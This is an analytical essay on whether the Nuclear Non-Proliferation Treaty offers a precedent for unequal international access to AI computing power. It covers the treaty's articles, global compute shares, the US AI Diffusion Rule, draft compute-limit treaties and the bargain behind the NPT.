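# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a Precedent for Unequal Access to AI Computing Power

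## What the treaty says and how AI computing power is distributed

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement on who may possess nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Five members, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, are classed as nuclear-weapon states and may keep their nuclear weapons. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states, which renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspection in exchange for a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament.

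Some writers on AI policy have proposed a similar division of states based on their access to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. This would create a compute hierarchy, in which some states are allowed more compute than others. No treaty creates one today, but a few countries already hold most of the chips and the United States restricts exports of the best ones, so any such treaty would start from an existing inequality.

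### The articles of the treaty

The treaty has eleven articles, and the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", and from helping any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Article II bars the non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving such weapons, making them or seeking help in making them. The ban on transfers applies even between nuclear-weapon states, but the ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, so one nuclear-weapon state may help another design its weapons. Neither article stops the five nuclear-weapon states from building more weapons for themselves.

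Article III sets up safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that no one diverts nuclear material to weapons. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude an agreement with the agency covering all nuclear material (roughly, uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all its peaceful activities, whether on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, but the article's second paragraph bars them and every other member from supplying nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. The third paragraph requires inspectors to avoid hampering members' economic or technological development.

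Article IV sets out what the non-nuclear-weapon states receive. It recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II. States still dispute how far this right extends. Members also commit to facilitating the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to must help develop peaceful uses elsewhere, with consideration for poorer regions. Article V also promised low-cost access to peaceful nuclear explosions for civil engineering, a technique states have since abandoned.

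The treaty deals with disarmament in a single sentence, Article VI. Each member, nuclear-armed or not, undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Article VI sets no deadline, whereas Article III requires safeguards agreements to enter into force within eighteen months of the start of talks. The treaty also gives no body the task of judging whether members have complied with Article VI.

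Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Under Article VIII, amending the treaty requires a majority of members that includes every nuclear-weapon state and every member of the IAEA's board, so any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block a change to its own status. Article VIII also provides for conferences, normally every five years, at which members review how the treaty is working. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member decides for itself whether this has happened, but must explain its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council. Article X also set an initial term of twenty-five years, and in May 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

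### Who belongs and who does not

Membership is close to universal. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists 191 members, most recently Palestine, which joined in 2015. That count includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Lawyers still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid, so some lists count 190. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are not members. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, they could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, so India, Israel and Pakistan would have to give up their nuclear arsenals.

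Iran may become the next state to try to withdraw under Article X. In September 2026, after US and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, 130 members of its parliament called for withdrawal. The Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* quotes their complaint of "structural discrimination" and their claim that Iran never received the benefits of Article IV. TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA* reports that on 23 November the foreign ministry said it had received no decision to leave and that Iran was still a member.

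The review process is also in poor condition. The May 2026 conference ended without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. An analysis from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, by a former European Union ambassador to the IAEA, attributes the immediate breakdown to a paragraph about Iran and the deeper one to nuclear powers' unwillingness to accept new constraints. It also says that inspections continue to function. A control regime can evidently keep working for years after its members stop agreeing on whether it is fair.

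### What compute is

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters. In a training run, chips pass text or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust the parameters slightly, over and over. The size of a run is the total count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For the common type of language model a rule of thumb gives

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

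where a token is a fragment of a word. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text would need about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at best around 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. The run would then occupy some 26,000 such chips for 100 days. Running the finished model for its users takes further chips, for as long as the service lasts.

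Unlike an ordinary processor, an AI chip does enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once. It combines a logic chip with stacks of fast memory in one package, and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Few companies can make one. According to *AI chip sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, five designers account for the large majority of the world's AI compute: Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, which are American, and Huawei, which is Chinese. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Nvidia's share at over 60 percent. The same report notes that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. South Korean firms supply much of the memory, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

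These facts explain why proposals for controlling AI so often begin with hardware. Software is easy to copy and send across a border undetected. Chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, and a large training run needs thousands of them in a building with a conspicuous electricity supply. Sastry and colleagues made this case in 2024, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, sets out their reasoning and the limits they saw in comparing chips with uranium. Hidden chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. And once a model's trained parameters are leaked or publicly released, other people can run it without repeating the training. Nuclear technology has no close equivalent, because someone who steals a bomb design still needs fissile material.

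Smuggling into China shows that counting AI chips is not enough to control where they go. Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, once from allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and once from the volumes offered by resellers inside China, and the two ranges overlapped substantially. The combined estimate is between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit that measures other chips by their performance relative to an H100) through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Even the low end of the range would mean that a large number of chips entered China in violation of export rules.

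### Which countries have it

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (27 October 2026) gives the newest estimate by country: since 2022, some 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Its researchers combined customs records with data on domestic production. Customs records are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, so most chips cross at least one border on the way to a data centre.

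The US lead in AI compute is widening. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly figures, puts the US share of new compute at 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but they were weaker. Export controls account for part of that, and Chinese industry is far from filling the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

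Other counts give different shares, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by the company that owns them, and Epoch AI has used the same data to total the holdings of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. An older Epoch AI estimate added up the known chip clusters in each country.

| Estimate | What it measures | United States | China |
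|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 to mid-2026 | Compute by country of destination | 72% | about 10% |
| Epoch AI and Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Compute by owner | 71% (five companies alone) | just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Known clusters by location | about 75% | 15% |

All the Chinese figures are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the cluster data in its charts, warned that they should be treated as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little. Even so, the American lead is far larger than any plausible error in them.

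Most other countries have small shares. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts the European Union's share below 5 percent in 2025 and finds no major publicly known concentration of AI chips operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Britain and France, both nuclear-weapon states, have only marginal shares. In a compute hierarchy based on present holdings, the five states privileged by the NPT would therefore hold very different positions. The United States would be far ahead, China would be a distant second, and Britain, France and Russia would be among the countries that ask for access.

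*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because many owners rent out capacity over the internet. A laboratory in Nairobi can train a model on chips in Texas. Article III of the NPT ties inspection to a state's territory, jurisdiction and control, and none of these would bring the laboratory's work under inspection in Kenya. Remote use could also give a country considerable access without it ever receiving a chip, though the chip's owner could end that access at any time.

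### Who has drawn the nuclear comparison

People were comparing AI with nuclear technology before they applied the comparison to chips. In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international body for advanced AI similar to the IAEA, and by then scholars had been drawing on nuclear history for some years. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that make the comparison. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their reference lists. She included only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations. Critics who think the comparison is useless would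 therefore seldom appear among the 43, because they have little reason to work through a nuclear case.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. Some cover the 1940s, when physicists tried to keep fission research secret and the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Others deal with strategy between rival powers, including deterrence and denying key inputs to outsiders, and treat chips as the equivalent of fissile material. A large group concerns international institutions and agreements. The IAEA is the most popular model in this group, and at least one proposal is based on the NPT itself. The rest draw lessons for domestic safety from the regulation of nuclear power plants, such as requiring a developer to demonstrate in advance that risks stay below a set level.

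The papers that use this precedent give similar reasons for it: AI has civilian and military uses, it could shift the balance of power, and its worst accidents or misuses might be global catastrophes. They also acknowledge large differences. AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and governments have no shared view of its dangers comparable to the one they formed about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

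Hatz concludes that these differences weaken the analogy less than critics suppose, because most authors do not use the nuclear case as a template. They take from it both warnings and concepts such as deterrence and stability. The comparison also makes proposals that would otherwise sound extravagant seem respectable. This is a persuasive account of the literature, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to copy a particular clause, because copying depends on the two cases being alike in the respect that made the clause work.

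Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In their account, the NPT became possible only later, when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the spread of weapons to third countries. One country now has 72 percent of compute and its main rival has about 10 percent, so a proposal to freeze this distribution looks more like the Baruch Plan than the 1968 NPT.

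Hanson (2026) calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty remarkably successful overall, but at risk of fraying because of its inherent inequalities and the growing grievance of non-nuclear-weapon states, above all in the Global South. A compute regime (international rules on who may hold or use large amounts of computing power) might borrow the treaty's division between privileged and restricted states, its inspections, its promise of peaceful benefits or its loosely worded duties for the privileged states. Which of these could it copy, and what would the restricted states want in return?

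## Where the line between haves and have-nots is drawn

A regime that divides states into haves and have-nots can sort them by date, conduct or discretion. A date rule admits only the states that had done a particular thing by a given day. A conduct rule admits any state that meets known conditions, at any time. Under a discretionary rule, one government keeps a list and can change it. The NPT uses a date rule. The fullest attempt so far at a compute hierarchy, an American export rule of January 2025, relied mainly on discretion, with conditions for those who wanted more chips.

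### The cut-off of 1 January 1967

Five states had exploded a nuclear device before the cut-off date in Article IX: the United States (1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, eighteen months after that date, so no government could qualify as a nuclear-weapon state by rushing a test.

The definition depends only on a past nuclear test, not on a state's power, behaviour or attitude to the treaty. China denounced the treaty for years and joined only in 1992, but it entered as a nuclear-weapon state because of its 1964 test. France and India both abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in June 1968, according to the roll call that the IAEA printed with the text, but only France was entitled to join later as a nuclear-weapon state. It did so in 1992.

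India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Article IX covers explosive devices of every kind, so the label made no difference, but the test came too late for India to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. The test broke no NPT obligation because India had never joined. China had tested less than ten years earlier, and the legal difference between the two countries rests entirely on that gap, which Indian diplomats have long attacked as arbitrary.

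South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state and disclosed the programme in 1993. It could join in that category because Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a device before 1967, and South Africa had not. The five nuclear-weapon states could not switch so easily, because the definition, read literally, lets no state join or leave the group. Britain would still meet it even if it destroyed its last warhead, and would still be exempt from the inspections that Article III requires of everyone else.

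Japan has never built a nuclear weapon, but it has enrichment plants, long experience of separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, and more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as its working figure for the plutonium needed to make one bomb. Few specialists doubt that Japan could make a weapon if it chose to. If the treaty classified states by ability, Japan would be close to the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Instead, the treaty groups Japan with states that have no reactor at all and relies on inspectors to confirm that it does not build a weapon.

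### Why the class is closed

A state that becomes powerful after the treaty's cut-off date has no lawful way to join the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, since each of them can veto an amendment and has a reason to do so. A rising state can accept non-nuclear status, stay outside the treaty or withdraw. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside. This is a disadvantage for everyone else, because Article I does not bar these three nuclear-armed states from sharing their weapons and designs.

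The usual defence of the treaty's fixed cutoff date is that an open class would reward proliferation. The only objective qualification for being a nuclear-weapon state is having nuclear weapons, which the treaty exists to stop states from acquiring. If the treaty granted the higher status to any state that exploded a device, every government close to a bomb would know how to gain that status, and would have another reason to do so if a neighbour gained it first. Admitting India alone would not avoid the problem, because Pakistan would have the same claim and other governments would expect the date to move again.

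This is a strong argument against recognizing any state that tests a nuclear weapon as a nuclear-weapon state. It is a weaker argument against recognizing states for good conduct, such as strict export controls or a halt to testing, though that rule would still have to admit states that had built weapons in defiance of the treaty's purpose.

Owning a large number of chips is not an offence, so a compute regime could reward compliance by promoting states that have secure data centres, report accurately and control resale. The nuclear argument for a closed class applies only if the aim is to limit how many states can train the most capable systems, because then each new entrant undermines that aim however well it behaves.

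A cutoff date would also be harder to apply to compute. Seismometers and air samples reveal a nuclear test to other governments within days, but a training run produces no such signal. Companies usually carry out these runs, sometimes on chips in another country, so negotiators would have to decide which state each run counts for.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, generally called the AI Diffusion Rule. No other country agreed to this export regulation, but it applied worldwide because it also covered chips made abroad with American technology. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US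 BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, contains the list of countries and the limits.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States and 18 partners, among them Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | National cap, with ways to exceed it |
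| Arms-embargoed | China, Russia, Iran and others, plus Macau | Presumption that BIS would refuse a licence |

The rule split the five nuclear-weapon states, with Britain and France in the top group and China and Russia in the bottom one. It contained no general test of who was a close ally. Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle group, while neutral Ireland was in the top one.

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,824. Each middle-group country could receive 790 million TPP over the three years from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 49,900 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,824), which the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounded to 50,000. A chip twice as fast used twice as much of the allowance. xAI's Colossus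 data centre in the United States had 100,000 H100s at the time. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gave no figures for the years after 2027, on the grounds that security needs and the industry were changing too fast.

There were several ways to get more:

- **Small orders.** A company could import about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, and these did not count against its country's cap.
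- **Government assurances.** A government that aligned its export controls, clean-energy policy and technology security with those of the United States could have its cap doubled, to about 100,000 chips.
- **National approval for a company.** A firm from any country outside the embargoed group could apply for its own allowance in a given country, rising from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. This was separate from the national cap.
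- **Universal approval.** Companies based in favoured countries could build data centres across the middle group, with up to 7 percent of their computing power in any one country and 25 percent in the group as a whole. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs at home.

To get national approval, a company had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud services, have no ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies, and remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain. It also had to report its stock of chips and its customers twice a year and let American officials review its records on site. For a company from the middle group, approval also depended on an arrangement between its government and Washington that either government could end.

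Companies could qualify for more chips through their conduct, but countries' membership of the favoured group was discretionary. A company in Bangalore could obtain far more chips than India's basic cap allowed by meeting a known list of requirements, but the rule described no procedure by which India could earn a place in the favoured group. Approved companies in the middle group also lacked the favoured group's general right to use their chips as they chose. Without special permission they could not train the most advanced controlled models outside the favoured countries, and they could fine-tune such a model only up to a quarter of the operations used in its original training.

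Analysts disagreed about how much the caps would have hurt India. *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs?*, from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, noted that the government's own programme then aimed for only 10,000 to 18,000 chips, far below the limits. Carnegie Endowment's analysts expected India to reach its cap quickly. Both could be right, since the programme's target covered only public procurement, while the cap applied to the whole economy over three years. Takshashila also warned that companies could become dependent on American hardware, because one that built its data centres to American conditions would find it costly to switch to Chinese hardware later.

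The Carnegie analysts wanted a replacement rule to make explicit that a country could move up, partly to dispel the impression that the United States meant to exclude the Global South permanently. They also advised against specifying the reforms required, so that the United States could keep its bargaining power. These aims conflict, because outsiders will be persuaded they can move up only if they can tell when they have met the criteria, and if the United States published the criteria, it would reduce its bargaining power.

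The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most of its obligations were to apply, so no country found out how the system would work in practice. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* reported that BIS planned to publish a formal notice and a replacement rule but had given no date for the latter. Since then Washington has licensed chips largely through separate arrangements with governments and companies.

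The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule after four months removed a cap that many countries disliked, but it also removed the published route to exceeding that cap. When a government draws the line at its own discretion, the line can move whenever that government's policy changes. Article IX of the NPT has kept the same states on each side since 1970, so governments have been able to plan around it, however much they resent it.

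### A threshold that applies to everyone

A regime could also restrict activities and leave states unranked. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted such an agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards AI far more capable than people as a threat to human survival. Every member would have to obey the same limits, including the United States and China:

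- no new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP;
- no further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP;
- prior approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP;
- no group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside a declared and monitored facility.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the training limit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the hardware limit would affect university laboratories and small companies as well as the largest developers.

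The online notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders, explain how the hardware and training limits fit together. Sixteen undeclared H100s running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the prohibited level. A lower hardware limit would be safer but harder to enforce. According to the notes, inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and would probably find one with 10,000, but sites with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to locate.

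All members are allowed to do the same things, but they do not have an equal say in decisions. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the governing council initially consists of the United States and China. Both must agree to any new decision, and either can veto the technical body that runs the system. Inspectors from both countries must be physically present and give written approval before anyone starts a run above 10²² FLOP. A Brazilian university with a permitted project would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments. Those governments would also need each other's consent for their own runs, however, and they would pay for the system. The council could admit more states, but the draft sets no conditions that would entitle a state to a seat.

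*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version on the book's website, keeps the same training limits but changes the institutions. All members would meet in a conference with one vote each. A 15-seat council would have five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states, and ten for states elected by region. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and a proposed run would count as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. A limit on FLOP is evidently compatible with very different distributions of power, and for most states the choice between these two councils may matter as much as where the training limit is set.

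Both versions also draw a line by date. Scher and colleagues estimated that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep using these, but nobody could train a new one of that size without an exemption. A country whose companies had built large models before the agreement took effect would keep them, while a country that started later could not build its own. Many of the existing models are open to download, which reduces the difference but does not remove it, because the owners of the best closed models would still control who used them.

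States outside the agreement would also be barred from owning or operating chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. This dividing line depends on a state's conduct, and a state could cross it by joining and accepting inspection.

### What a fixed FLOP line is worth after five years

A compute threshold is a proxy for a model's capability, which regulators cannot measure in advance. As researchers find better training methods, a given level of capability requires less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed falls about threefold each year.

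Take a line at 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule began to control the export of closed models' trained parameters. After five years of threefold improvement, the compute needed for a given result has fallen by 3⁵, or 243 times. A model that now needs 10²⁶ FLOP would need

10²⁶ ÷ 243 ≈ 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

If the threshold stayed the same, a developer just below it could produce a system that would take 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to produce today. To keep blocking the same capability, regulators would have to lower the threshold to 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

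The effect on small clusters is even greater. At the speed assumed in the MIRI notes, sixteen H100s would need about 200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Five years later, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 300 days. The cluster would still be below the hardware limit, and its owner would not have had to declare it.

The threefold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute requirement halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) re-examined the 22,000-fold gain that the earlier work implied for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and, after adding estimates from other research, could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest appeared only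 at large scale. When they extrapolated to the largest models, the total reached 6,930-fold, mainly because of the switch from an older design to the transformer, which current language models use.

Spreading each total over the eleven years gives a steady annual rate of about 2.2-fold at large scale and at most 1.5-fold at small scale. The table applies all these estimates to the same 10²⁶ line.

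| Estimate | Fall in required compute over five years | Line that would still stop the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 243 times | 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 20 times | 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 4,096 times | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large scale | 56 times | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | at most 8 times | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or higher |

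Even the slowest of these rates would make a fixed threshold badly outdated within a decade. But the rates vary too widely for negotiators to sensibly write a schedule of reductions into a treaty. Averages also hide sudden jumps. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer alone cut requirements 7.2-fold, roughly two years of ordinary progress. The small-scale result suggests that developers with little compute gain less from new methods than those with a lot. If so, a fixed threshold would become outdated more slowly for poorer states than the headline figure implies.

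Scher and colleagues would slow the erosion of the thresholds by banning research into better training methods and allowing monitored runs to use only approved techniques. If a delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could also change the thresholds immediately for thirty days, and the United States and China would have to agree to keep the change after that. The NPT needs no such provisions, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year. Under a compute regime that tracked capability, a discovery made elsewhere could take away a state's right to run a project it had carried out lawfully the year before.

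Whether the line should fall over time depends on its purpose. The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model parameters could rise as open models improved, because the rule exempted any model that took less compute than would be needed to match the best openly published one. This made sense for a rule meant to protect an American lead, since there is little point in withholding what anyone can download. In the notice reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS cited a 2018 law that makes continued US technological leadership part of national security. A regime meant to prevent dangerous capabilities would have to lower its line as methods improved, including for the leading compute states (those it leaves freest to train advanced systems), whereas one meant to preserve a lead could let the line rise for everyone else, provided that the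 leaders advanced faster.

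## Whether the treaty was a bargain, and who gained from it

Diplomats often call the NPT a grand bargain. H-Diplo/ISSF's *ISSF Forum 8* (2015) describes the traditional version, in which states without nuclear weapons renounced them in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a credible promise of disarmament. If states stay in the treaty because of these benefits, a compute regime will need to offer benefits of its own. If they stay for other reasons, such as fear of what their neighbours or the great powers would do, a compute regime could copy Articles IV and VI word for word and still fail.

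### The claim, premise by premise

The bargain account makes three claims:

1. Some non-nuclear-weapon states gave up a weapon they could have built and might have wanted.
2. They received peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament in return.
3. Each promise depends on the others, so a failure by the nuclear-weapon states weakens everyone else's obligation.

Only a minority of the treaty's members gave up a weapon they could have built. In 1963 the US Defense Department forecast eight new nuclear-armed states, which would have made twelve in all (Knox and Squassoni, 2021). Carl Robichaud, who directs grants for work on nuclear risk, lists the eight in the magazine Asterisk: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China, India, Israel and South Africa later built the bomb. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany joined the treaty without one and are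 among the clearest cases of real sacrifice. Countries with no reactor and no prospect of a weapons programme gave up almost nothing by joining.

### What the negotiators traded, 1965 to 1968

The United States submitted a draft treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva in August 1965, and the Soviet Union submitted its own to the UN General Assembly a month later. Neither draft had an article on disarmament or on a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The superpowers were arguing about an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, including West Germany. The Soviet draft would have banned the fleet, while the American draft did not rule it out.

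Eight members of the committee belonged to neither alliance: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). In September 1965 they replied jointly that a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons should come with, or lead to, tangible steps to halt the arms race and reduce existing stocks. The General Assembly took up their case in resolution 2028 of 19 November 1965, which passed by 93 votes to none with 5 abstentions. It laid down five principles for the treaty:

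- no loopholes through which any state could spread nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly;
- "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers;
- a step towards general disarmament and, in particular, nuclear disarmament;
- workable provisions to make the treaty effective;
- no interference with regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of a whole area.

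The word "balance" did not specify how much each side owed or when. A government could read it as requiring disarmament measures in the treaty itself, or only a commitment to discuss them later.

The superpowers settled their own dispute first. In late 1966 the United States gave up the option of transferring control of nuclear weapons to a multinational force, and the Soviet Union stopped objecting to American-controlled weapons in allied countries. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the treaty. The drafts recognised a right to peaceful use, but they mentioned disarmament only in the preamble and left the article on inspections blank.

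The other governments then sought changes to the text. Mexico proposed binding duties to assist peaceful nuclear development and to pursue disarmament negotiations, and the treaty included weaker versions of both. Sweden obtained the words "at an early date" in what became Article VI. Italy and others objected to an unlimited term, and the final text set an initial term of 25 years. The superpowers refused to list specific disarmament measures, such as a complete ban on nuclear tests. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Many governments still thought it unfair, and the Argentines called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

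The record supports the claim that the non-nuclear states received promises in return, though on poor terms. The superpowers pursued the ban from the start. They added the promises later, because other governments insisted, and weakened them in the process. A compute regime drafted by the United States, alone or with China, would probably begin the same way, with precise restrictions and vague compensation. Governments that wanted precise compensation would have to demand it before signing.

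### Whether the promises depend on each other

The treaty links its promises in only one direction. The Article IV right to peaceful nuclear technology is subject to Articles I and II, so a state that seeks the bomb weakens its claim to that technology. No clause releases a state from Article II if the nuclear-weapon states neglect Article VI. General treaty law allows members to suspend a treaty after a serious breach, but a government relying on that rule would have to prove that others had failed even to negotiate in good faith.

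The link is therefore mainly political. *Is the NPT unraveling?*, a study of speeches at review conferences, reports that people in the 1960s doubted other states would renounce the bomb indefinitely and accept that a few kept theirs. A promise of disarmament made this division look temporary.

After the review conference failed in May 2026, Alexis Cudey argued in *A Broken Bargain?*, written for the British security think tank BASIC, that governments now treat the treaty's obligations as separable. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February 2026 without a successor. Meanwhile, the pressure to prevent proliferation fell on Iran, North Korea and states that might want the option of a bomb, such as South Korea and Saudi Arabia. In Cudey's view, the treaty keeps its legal force in these conditions but loses legitimacy because only one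 side is expected to show restraint.

His evidence supports the complaint of imbalance better than his warning that the bargain may soon break down. No state has left the treaty over slow disarmament. A few members, such as Iraq and Libya, ran secret weapons programmes, but almost all non-nuclear-weapon states have kept to Article II. Many did so while complaining that the nuclear powers were ignoring Article VI, so something besides the disarmament promise must be keeping them in the treaty.

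The nuclear powers' promise to disarm matters more when they ask other states for something new. About 140 states have accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Brazil announced in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Such resistance would do more damage to an AI compute treaty, because members would have to keep agreeing to lower FLOP thresholds as training methods improved.

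### Collusion between the superpowers

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) offers a different explanation, likening the United States and the Soviet Union to a cartel. Each wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but each also had a reason to go easy on its own friends and leave the unpopular work of enforcement to the other. By acting together, they could share this burden and, as Maddux (2017) summarises the argument in *Article Review Forum 68*, avoid being exploited by each other.

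Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' motive to trouble inside their own alliances. France left NATO's military command six years after its first nuclear test, and China's first test followed its public quarrel with Moscow. Both superpowers had learned that an ally with its own nuclear weapons is harder to control.

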